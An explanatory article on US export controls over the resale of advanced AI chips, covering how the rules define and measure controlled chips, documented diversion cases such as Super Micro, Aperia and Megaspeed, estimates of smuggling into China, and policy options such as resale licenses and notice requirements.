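# Resale controls on advanced AI chips: why governments want to approve second sales, and how approval could be enforced

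## How AI chips are sold, resold and controlled

Resale controls on AI chips are rules that make a second or later sale depend on a government's approval, on notice to that government, or on a condition in the original license. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or the newer B200. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. It also has the most developed resale controls, because American companies design most of the leading chips and American technology goes into making nearly all of them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

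Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur lawfully bought twenty servers full of H100s in 2024. In December 2026 it wants newer machines and offers the old ones to another Malaysian company across town. No American takes part in the sale, and nothing crosses a border. US law used to allow such a sale without a license, provided that the buyer was an ordinary Malaysian business with ordinary plans. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The seller now needs a license from Washington, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the seller meets certain reporting duties.

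### Chips, servers and processing power

AI chips are seldom sold or resold individually. A common unit of sale is a server with eight accelerators, wired together to share work, plus conventional processors, memory and networking equipment. Twenty H100 servers of this size hold 160 accelerators.

Export rules need a way to separate advanced chips from ordinary ones, and a list of product names would go out of date as soon as a designer renamed or reworked a product. US rules therefore measure what a chip can do, by its total processing performance (TPP):

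TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster but less precise, and many chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length offsets this difference in speed. The regulation counts each multiply-accumulate step, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

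Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 (989 × 16). At 8 bits, the speed is about 1,979 trillion operations per second and the TPP is nearly the same, at 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Nvidia's advertising often shows speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip half of the calculation because the numbers in it are zeros. TPP excludes that shortcut. The October 2023 version of the US rules put data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the most tightly controlled class, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

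License applicants are to calculate a server's TPP by adding up the TPP of every chip in it, according to instructions carried in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations. An eight-chip H100 server comes to about 127,000, and the twenty servers in Kuala Lumpur to about 2.5 million. The November 2026 rule's threshold for renting computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies is 12 million, or about 95 eight-chip H100 servers.

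### From the designer to the end customer

Nvidia designs its chips and contracts out their manufacture, mostly to the Taiwanese company TSMC. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), by independent researcher Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes how AI chips reach end customers. Some customers buy directly from the chip designer, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, and others through distributors and resellers. A distributor is a wholesaler that rarely deals with end customers itself. It usually works through resellers, which find the customer and close the sale.

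Avellar and Grunewald name three major distributors of AI chips, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, while the resellers are numerous smaller firms around the world. A regulator could get to know three distributors well but has little hope of doing the same with every small hardware dealer in Southeast Asia. A used-server sale like the one in Kuala Lumpur adds another seller, from outside the chip business.

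Each firm in the chain has a contract with the next one and usually with nobody further down. Nvidia may know which server builder took a batch of chips, and the builder may know which distributor took the finished servers, but neither has an automatic right to see the invoice for a reseller's sale to a data center. Government records also become less complete further down the chain. An exporter shipping from the United States must file the details electronically before the goods leave, and BIS can consult those filings. A sale between two Malaysian companies involves no shipment from the United States, so it produces no such filing. Avellar and Grunewald point out that even when BIS has data, the figures record cumulative shipments, so BIS cannot tell from them how many chips a site holds today.

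Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to close the gap by tracing every chip from invoice to invoice, because investigators would need access to company records in many jurisdictions and sometimes inspections abroad, which depend on cooperation from foreign governments. They conclude that document checks are most practical for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers, but this use leaves out most of the resale market.

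### Export, re-export and in-country transfer

US law does not regulate "resale" under that name. It regulates three acts, and a resale may amount to any of them.

In the simplest case, an export is a shipment from the United States to another country. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The Kuala Lumpur company would be re-exporting its servers if it sold them to a buyer in Jakarta. The sale across town is an in-country transfer, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change in who uses an item, or what it is used for, within one foreign country.

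That definition does not mention ownership. If the company sold its servers to a bank and leased them back to do the same work, the end user and end use would stay the same, so on the wording alone there would probably be no transfer. But a company that keeps its servers in the same racks and puts them to a new use has made a transfer without selling anything. The November 2026 rule relies on this to require a license when a data center that bought its chips lawfully later starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, even though no chip has moved.

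### How US law reaches foreign chips and foreign sellers

Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and a server may travel from there to Malaysia without entering the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still claims authority over it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (BIS, 2015) sets out several ways an item can fall under the EAR. An item does so if it is made in the United States, or if it is made abroad and controlled American parts make up more than a set percentage of its value. For AI chips, the most important route is the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant that is itself such a product. Because chip designers and factories depend heavily on American design software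 and manufacturing equipment, the rule covers most advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

The foreign direct product rule currently covers advanced computing chips bound for any country, although it otherwise applies only to goods bound for specified destinations. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope while removing most of the earlier rule that had introduced it.

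EAR coverage does not lapse with time. Under BIS guidance, a US-origin item remains covered however many times people re-export, transfer or sell it. Whoever makes the next transfer must comply, whatever their nationality. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), from the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice, summarizes the principle as "the law follows the goods" (quoted in Avellar and Grunewald). It warned companies outside the United States that they can face enforcement, including criminal prosecution, for breaking US export law.

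Most trade in goods covered by the EAR can go ahead without a license. Whether a sale needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. For AI chips, the most important country list is Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. It includes China, which for export-control purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so rules on AI chips often refer to "Macau or Country Group D:5". The license requirement also depends on where the buyer is headquartered, not just where the chips are delivered. A data center in Singapore that belongs to a Beijing company counts as a Chinese customer, and selling advanced chips to it has required a license for years.

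BIS issues a license for a particular export, re-export or other regulated activity after an application. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations for transactions that would otherwise need a license. The seller must meet the stated conditions but does not have to apply. The difference matters for resale because officials can refuse a license before the goods move. Under an exception, the seller decides whether it qualifies, and BIS may or may not review that judgment later.

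### Knowledge, and who is liable after a resale

Many duties under the EAR arise only if the seller has "knowledge" of a fact, such as that the buyer plans to send the chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the term more broadly than it is used in everyday speech, covering both certainty or near certainty that a fact is so and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." Officials may infer such awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning more. A dealer who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking can therefore have knowledge in the legal sense.

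The standard is still fairly easy for sellers to meet. In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies to watch for red flags, meaning signs that a deal is not what it seems, and to inquire when they see one. If there are none, and no specific rule requires more, the seller may rely on the customer's statements without checking them. It may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing where the goods will end up. What an employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge. But a distributor that sells to a normal-looking reseller and sees no red flags has met the standard, even if the servers turn up in Shenzhen a year later.

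Avellar and Grunewald conclude that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after distributors or resellers sell the chips on, unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert them to an unauthorized place or use. The foreign reseller is liable for its own sales. BIS can impose civil penalties on it without going through another agency, while a criminal case requires the Justice Department to obtain an indictment and then, usually, an extradition. This puts much of the legal risk on the firms that are hardest for American officials to find and bring to court.

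In the Malaysian case, suppose the buyer across town ships the twenty servers on to China without a license, which is an unlawful re-export. Before November 2026, the seller would have been liable mainly if it knew, or had avoided knowing, what the buyer intended. Now the sale needs a license because the chips are in Malaysia, whatever the seller suspected about the buyer. Perhaps the clearest legal advantage of a resale license is that an official can review the transaction without first having to show what anyone knew.

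### The controls since 2022

The first controls on AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on October 7, 2022, dealt mainly with China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the technical test and extended the license requirement to many more countries, including all of Country Group D:5 and much of the Middle East and Central Asia, but not Malaysia. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, but the next administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls by moving applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded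 the AI Diffusion Rule and extended license requirements to sales to or within Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to chips for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

The 2026 rule rarely mentions AI and refers instead to "Super Intelligence (SI)" chips and models, because an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" in official use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). A footnote treats the new term as a substitute for the old one, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is what earlier rules would have called an advanced AI chip. The abbreviation can mislead, because the EAR already used SI for "Significant Items", an unrelated category in its list of reasons for controlling an item.

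## How chips reach banned buyers after a lawful sale

In most of the large cases that prosecutors and journalists have documented, a supplier sold servers to a customer outside China, with paperwork naming an acceptable end user, and the chips were then sent to China. The most detailed estimate of this trade, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, puts the total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a more powerful chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI also found that every known diversion case had involved a middleman.

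The first sale is already part of the offense if the buyer lies about the end user or someone at the seller knows who the real end user is. Even then, the seller's paperwork looks much like that of a lawful sale, and the chips move to China later.

### Super Micro and the dummy servers

The largest case concerns Super Micro, a California server builder. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The three were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the company's co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, when the US government tightened its chip controls.

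Prosecutors allege that the servers went first to a pass-through company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls "Company-1". They say it ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers working with the defendants moved most of them on to China. The indictment gives a firm figure for only part of this traffic, $510 million worth of servers that reached China in April and May 2025, so Epoch AI treated the true amount as somewhere between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The upper figure would be about 80,000 chips.

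In December 2025, a US Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. The real ones had already gone to China, prosecutors say, so Ting-Wei Sun helped set out dummy servers in their place and made false statements to the officer. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and a co-conspirator loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the dummies. An inspector who checked those serial numbers against a list might well have missed the substitution.

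Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to violate US export controls. The plea settles only Sun's part of the case. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and was still denying the charges in October, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw's trial was due in November 2026, but Patel reports that it has been postponed to March 2027. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

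Sending these servers to China already required a license. The conspirators allegedly evaded that requirement by concealing the shipment, and they could have concealed a local resale in the same way. Requiring a license for the second sale would have let officials ask questions earlier, but only about sales that somebody reported or that inspectors could discover.

### The Singapore server case

Singapore police and customs officers opened an investigation in February 2025 after an anonymous tip, and charged three men that month. The case concerns end-user statements, in which a buyer tells the supplier who will use the goods. According to Chua (2026) in *Nvidia chips case*, the main charges are that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies, allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the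 end user of the servers it was buying. A separate defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a firm called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that the servers were worth about $250 million for Aperia and $140 million for Li, or about 15,600 H100s in total.

The newest charges, brought against Shi Bingzhe on November 13, 2026, concern what happened next. Shi had been a director of one Singapore company, Superphi, and chief operating officer of another, NJ Global Financial. The two companies purportedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The average transaction was about 22 servers, roughly the size of the Kuala Lumpur sale in the previous section. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. On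 paper these were second sales between local firms, and if the servers were in Singapore at the time, a similar sale today would generally need a US license.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that companies under investigation sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia. Nobody has yet shown in court where the servers ended up. Police were trying to find out whether they had gone on from Malaysia, and needed records from the supplier and from other countries to do so. The ministry complains that Super Micro cooperated only to a limited extent, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had produced little.

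Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors have charged the defendants with fraud and money laundering. A conviction would establish that they deceived their suppliers about the end user, but not necessarily that any chip reached China. By mid-November 2026, five individuals and six companies faced charges. Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, faced 11, including nine additional charges that *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reported in July. Police had blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million in bank funds.

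### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company founded in 2023, came under suspicion because it had reportedly imported more Nvidia processors than were found at its sites. Bloomberg, whose reporting Epoch AI draws on, found that the company had imported at least 136,000 processors by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia cataloged the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 processors, which Epoch AI values at about $1.7 billion.

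Missing chips have not necessarily been smuggled. The servers could have been in a warehouse or on the way to a new data center, or Megaspeed could have sold them to another business in the region. A local sale would have left no US record, so an outsider can't easily tell an ordinary resale from a diversion. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went to China.

American and Singaporean officials investigated Megaspeed separately for months. The Commerce Department began in 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. On June 24, US agents and Singaporean officers checked Megaspeed's premises, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal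 investigation. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs had started its own inquiry in February 2025 but learned of the American interest only on the day of the check. Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they could not show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense over the suspected false declarations, but they gave the executive a stern warning for providing inaccurate information to them. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues.

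Malaysia is also investigating. On November 13, 2026, its trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit had re-exported any of the chips it imported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

Ten days later, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. For these seven, the listing requires a license for all items under the EAR, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) rightly notes that this is not a finding that diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law, according to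 *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). No US charges over the matter were public as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

### The market inside China

Once the chips are in China, dealers can trade them fairly openly because selling them breaks no Chinese law. The EAR still apply to the chips, but the US can do little to enforce them against a dealer who stays in China.

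In July 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors of restricted chips on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Many had dozens of chips to sell each month. A month later, *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock restricted chips. One vendor described customers who ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

The trade was larger by 2025. In April 2025, the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls, and Chinese buyers turned to the gray market. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion in smuggled AI chips was sold between then and July, about $400 million of it by one reseller, Gate of the Era. The most sought-after product was the B200, a far stronger chip than the H20. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in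 July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, and Epoch AI could not tell whether gray-market sales rose again.

High prices explain much of the appeal of reselling chips to banned buyers. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese buyers could be paying one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one deal in its database, a seller named Leslie Zhou supplied about 2,000 chips for $103 million, or roughly $51,500 each. The manufacturer would have charged about $50 million, which left some $53 million to cover costs and profit. The premium was smaller in another deal, in which a broker known as Mike sold 4,800 chips for $230 million, about 28 percent above the original price of $180 million. "The money is just too good," Greg Thomas, whose company ChainSentry monitors the semiconductor gray market, told Gerut (2026) in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being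 smuggled*.

Large orders did not always deter dealers. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million sale of 2,400 chips to a Chinese electrical-appliance company. The sale was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff, who came to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the chips among those that smugglers diverted.

Some Chinese buyers publish their purchases. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted, American-designed chips for about $1.7 million. The orders often bundled the chips with many other products and often went through regional resellers without an established license to sell Nvidia products. The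 China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry, bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor as of June 2026.

The sums in C4ADS's contracts are tiny compared with those in the other cases, and a contract from 2025 does not show when the chip entered China. The A100 has been controlled since October 2022, but machines imported before then may have lawfully stayed in the country and changed hands. The contracts are therefore better evidence of how ordinary buying restricted hardware has become than of how much hardware smugglers bring in. They are also a poor guide to current prices, because the tenders include older and weaker models. The average of about $30,000 a chip is lower than in the earlier deals, but this does not show that the premium has fallen.

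Licensed sales to China, which became easier to approve in January 2026, should reduce that premium if enough chips arrive. How much they have reduced it so far is uncertain.

### From reported cases to a total

Epoch AI calculated its total twice, once from the chips that leave legal trade and once from the market in China. For the first calculation, its researchers listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts they knew had failed. The listed allegations come to 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 of these and the Megaspeed case for about 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. Their shares are so large because Epoch AI counts a B200 as about two and a half H100s. All the other cases, including Singapore's, add about 30,000.

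The list could be too high, because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be too low, because it leaves out smuggling that nobody noticed. Epoch AI adjusted for both. It assumed that reports were about 80 percent accurate, made further allowances for individual cases, and then scaled the result up on the assumption that journalists and investigators had detected about a quarter of the chips. This produced a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. (Epoch AI thinks it 90 percent likely that the true figure lies within that interval.)

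The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), neither of which closely resembles chip smuggling. If the 150,000 H100-equivalents in the reported cases did reach China and were a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total was 600,000. At a detection rate of 10 percent, the total would be 1.5 million, and at 80 percent it would be less than 190,000. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note.

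The second calculation multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It assumed that a typical seller might handle about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit during the H20 ban. Some end users arrange their own smuggling without dealers, so Epoch AI scaled the result up again, assuming that dealers handle about 82 percent of the chips. The median estimate was about 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The calculation may count some chips twice, since dealers may sell to one another, and may include shops that claim to have chips but don't.

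Epoch AI then averaged the two results, giving more weight to the first, and estimated 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end of that interval is higher than in either calculation alone. As Epoch AI acknowledges, averaging the simulated results narrows the range and raises the median, so the added precision does not come from new evidence about chips.

The chips in the reported cases have about a quarter as much computing power as those that China imported legally or made itself, which implies a lawful supply of around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's total computing power at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, a third at the median and more than half at the top. These figures cover only chips physically in China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

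Earlier estimates were lower, partly because they covered an earlier period. In late 2023, an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the trade as fairly small but likely to grow. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist later estimated for CNAS that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work through 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

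| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | H100-equivalents in 2024 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – |
| Zakaria | – | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Most of the remaining gap comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumed more H100s and H200s in 2024, and more of the powerful B200s and B300s in 2025. The rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than it looks because they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its seller model from the same source.

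### Nvidia's objections and the limits of the evidence

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. But Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that same month, and in June Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told a House subcommittee that smuggling was happening. By November 2026, the US Department of Justice had charged seventeen defendants in six smuggling investigations. Lawmakers interviewed Huang behind closed doors on December 1, 2026, and questioned the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, about export controls and smuggling the next day, according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026).

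More recently, Nvidia argued in a statement to Gerut that diversion is "a recipe for failure", because large AI systems need support and the company provides none for diverted ones. Lack of support probably makes a smuggled system less useful, but buyers have evidently still paid well above the original price.

The company's claim about its partners' checks is better supported, because those checks have stopped some deals. Prosecutors accuse three men, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, of trying to buy servers for China by naming customers in Thailand as the buyers. One order, in October 2023, was for 750 servers at $170 million, and 600 of them had chips that needed a license for China. A supplier's compliance controls stopped that order, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. The allegations were still unproven when Gerut reported them in May 2026. Epoch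 AI's database leaves out failed attempts like these, so it cannot show how often checks at the first sale succeed.

The risk of an ordinary resale is also hard to judge from this evidence. Investigators look for sales in which chips reached banned buyers, and neither they nor Epoch AI have counted the resales that led to lawful use. Epoch AI's median estimate amounts to only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power.

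## Choosing between a license, a notice and a ban on resale

Most AI chips stay in lawful use, so a resale control has to stop a relatively small number of bad sales without delaying the many ordinary ones. Governments and researchers have come up with four main kinds of permission. Officials can require a license before every transfer, or let trusted owners sell if they report the sale. Officials can also attach resale limits to the license for the original sale. Finally, the country where the chips are can require its own permit before they leave.

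US rules on AI chips contain no separate ban on resale. The closest they come is a license requirement with a "presumption of denial", which means officials will refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it.

### A license before every transfer

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a week before President Biden left office in January 2025, would normally have required a license for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of an advanced AI chip, anywhere in the world. A sale of used servers between two companies in Kuala Lumpur or Warsaw would have needed US approval, even if nobody involved had a link to China.

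Close allies got the most generous exception. Companies from 18 countries and territories, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips without a license for use within that group. A Dutch company could have sold its old servers to another Dutch company without a license if the buyer's parent company was also from the group.

Another exception covered small orders. A buyer could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year, according to Mince (2025), in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, or 212 eight-chip servers. But the exception applied to exports and not to in-country transfers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, so it would not have covered a local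 resale. The Malaysian buyer of twenty used H100 servers could have imported ten times as many new ones from the United States under the exception, but would have needed a license to buy the used ones locally.

Large operators had a different route. BIS can approve a company in advance as a "validated end user", which may then receive chips without a license for each shipment. According to Mince, the AI Diffusion Rule split this program for data centers in two. A universal approval let companies from the United States and its close allies build in most of the world, while a national approval let other companies build in one country at a time. Under either approval, BIS would have vetted the operator but not an outside company that later wanted to buy its old servers, and that purchase would have needed a license unless another exception applied.

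For everyone else, a resale would have begun with an application naming the chips, the buyer and the intended use. BIS shares such applications with other departments, and the regulations allow up to 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president. Officials would have learned about the sale before it happened and could have refused it or attached conditions. While waiting for a decision, a dealer selling three-year-old servers may lose the customer, and the servers lose value. A license requirement also has no direct effect on sellers who never apply, such as the alleged Super Micro conspirators.

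The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, according to Morrison Foerster. Chip companies opposed the limits on how much computing power they could sell to most of the world, and countries such as Poland and Switzerland resented their exclusion from the favored group. The Commerce Department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The objections that led to the repeal had little to do with used servers. The repeal shows how hard it is to keep a worldwide license requirement in place, but it is weak evidence against a narrower one for resales in places where diversion is common.

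### A rule that stayed on the books

Commerce told its enforcement staff to ignore the AI Diffusion Rule, and announced the decision two days before companies were due to start complying. It did not repeal the rule, which would have required a formal rulemaking. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

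On May 12, 2026, GAO decided that Commerce's decision not to enforce the chip rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to submit each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before it can take effect, which gives Congress a chance to overturn it. Commerce argued that it had only told the public how it meant to use its discretion while it prepared a repeal. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepts that the repeal was unfinished and so not yet open to review, but finds that the decision not to enforce was final, applied to everyone, and changed what companies had to do. GAO contrasted it with a student-loan program in which the Education Department held back penalties for twelve months. Borrowers in that program still owed every payment and interest still accrued, whereas Commerce was acting as if the chip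 rule no longer existed.

GAO could not compel Commerce to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so little changed in practice. But the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule remained legally in effect. If so, a Malaysian company that sold used servers to a neighbor in late 2025 without a license was breaking a rule that officials had promised not to enforce. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the announcement.

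This instability is a particular problem for resale controls. The exporter of a new chip needs to know the law on the day of shipment, but an owner may resell the chip three or four years later, under another administration, and must then find out whether a foreign government's rule still applies.

### The March 2026 draft

BIS had tried to write a replacement well before that rescission. By March 2026 it had a 129-page draft, the sixth version, that would have required foreign buyers to obtain US licenses, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*. The draft had left the Commerce Department, a step that requires the secretary's signature, and the Office of Management and Budget was collecting other agencies' comments on it.

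The draft set stricter conditions for larger orders. News reports described a light review or an exemption for orders of fewer than about 1,000 chips. For orders of 200,000 or more, the buyer's government might have had to give security guarantees or invest in American data centers.

Tiers save officials' time, because most buyers are small and a single large data center matters more than dozens of little ones. They also give buyers a reason to split their orders. In the Singapore case, two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions. If each server held eight chips, they acquired more than 7,300 chips, but the average transaction was only about 180, so a limit of 1,000 per order would have caught few if any of them. A yearly limit for each buyer, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, is harder to get around. Smugglers can still set up more companies, so officials would also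 have to add together the purchases of buyers under common control.

Commerce withdrew the draft in mid-March, before any of this could be tested. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect President Trump's position, and an industry source called it "diffusion 2.0". Another administration official played it down as "a very, very early set of ideas". Axios reports that Trump sees chip exports as leverage in talks with individual countries, and a published set of thresholds would have left less to bargain over. When BIS returned to licensing local resales in November, it limited the new requirement to five countries.

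### Notice from trusted owners

A lighter approach would let some owners sell without waiting for government approval. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed this as part of a plan to track every high-end AI chip. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They want governments to record where advanced chips are and check that they stay there, much as governments do with enriched uranium.

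Hendrycks and colleagues propose that a seller apply for a license that identifies the chips, the recipient and any transfers already planned. Naming later transfers in advance works for a distributor that already has a customer, but it is less useful to a company that buys servers in 2024 and decides in 2026 to replace them. They also suggest exempting owners with a strong record of compliance from licensing, provided those owners notify the authorities of every resale or relocation.

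The word "relocation" makes this duty wider than current US law, because a company would have to report moving its own servers to another building even if their user and purpose stayed the same. Officials could then compare an up-to-date list with what they find on a visit. The plan depends on such visits. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a Singapore facility that buys chips under a valid license and reroutes them to China. Inspectors would notice that the chips were no longer at their declared location.

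A notice rule could have helped officials deal with the roughly 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed's sites. If the company had been required to report every sale and move, any local sale would have been on file. If chips were missing and no report was on file, the company would have broken the rule wherever the chips had ended up, and officials could have acted without first tracing servers across several borders.

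Hendrycks and colleagues leave open whether owners would have to give notice before a sale or could do so afterwards. Notice given afterwards helps investigators but can't stop the sale. The US has used advance notice for some chip exports. From October 2023, a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing let companies ship certain less powerful chips to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice, during which BIS could tell them to apply for a license instead. With a waiting period like that, notice works much like a license that is granted unless officials object. Officials don't have to write an approval for every harmless sale, but they still have to read the notices before the period ends.

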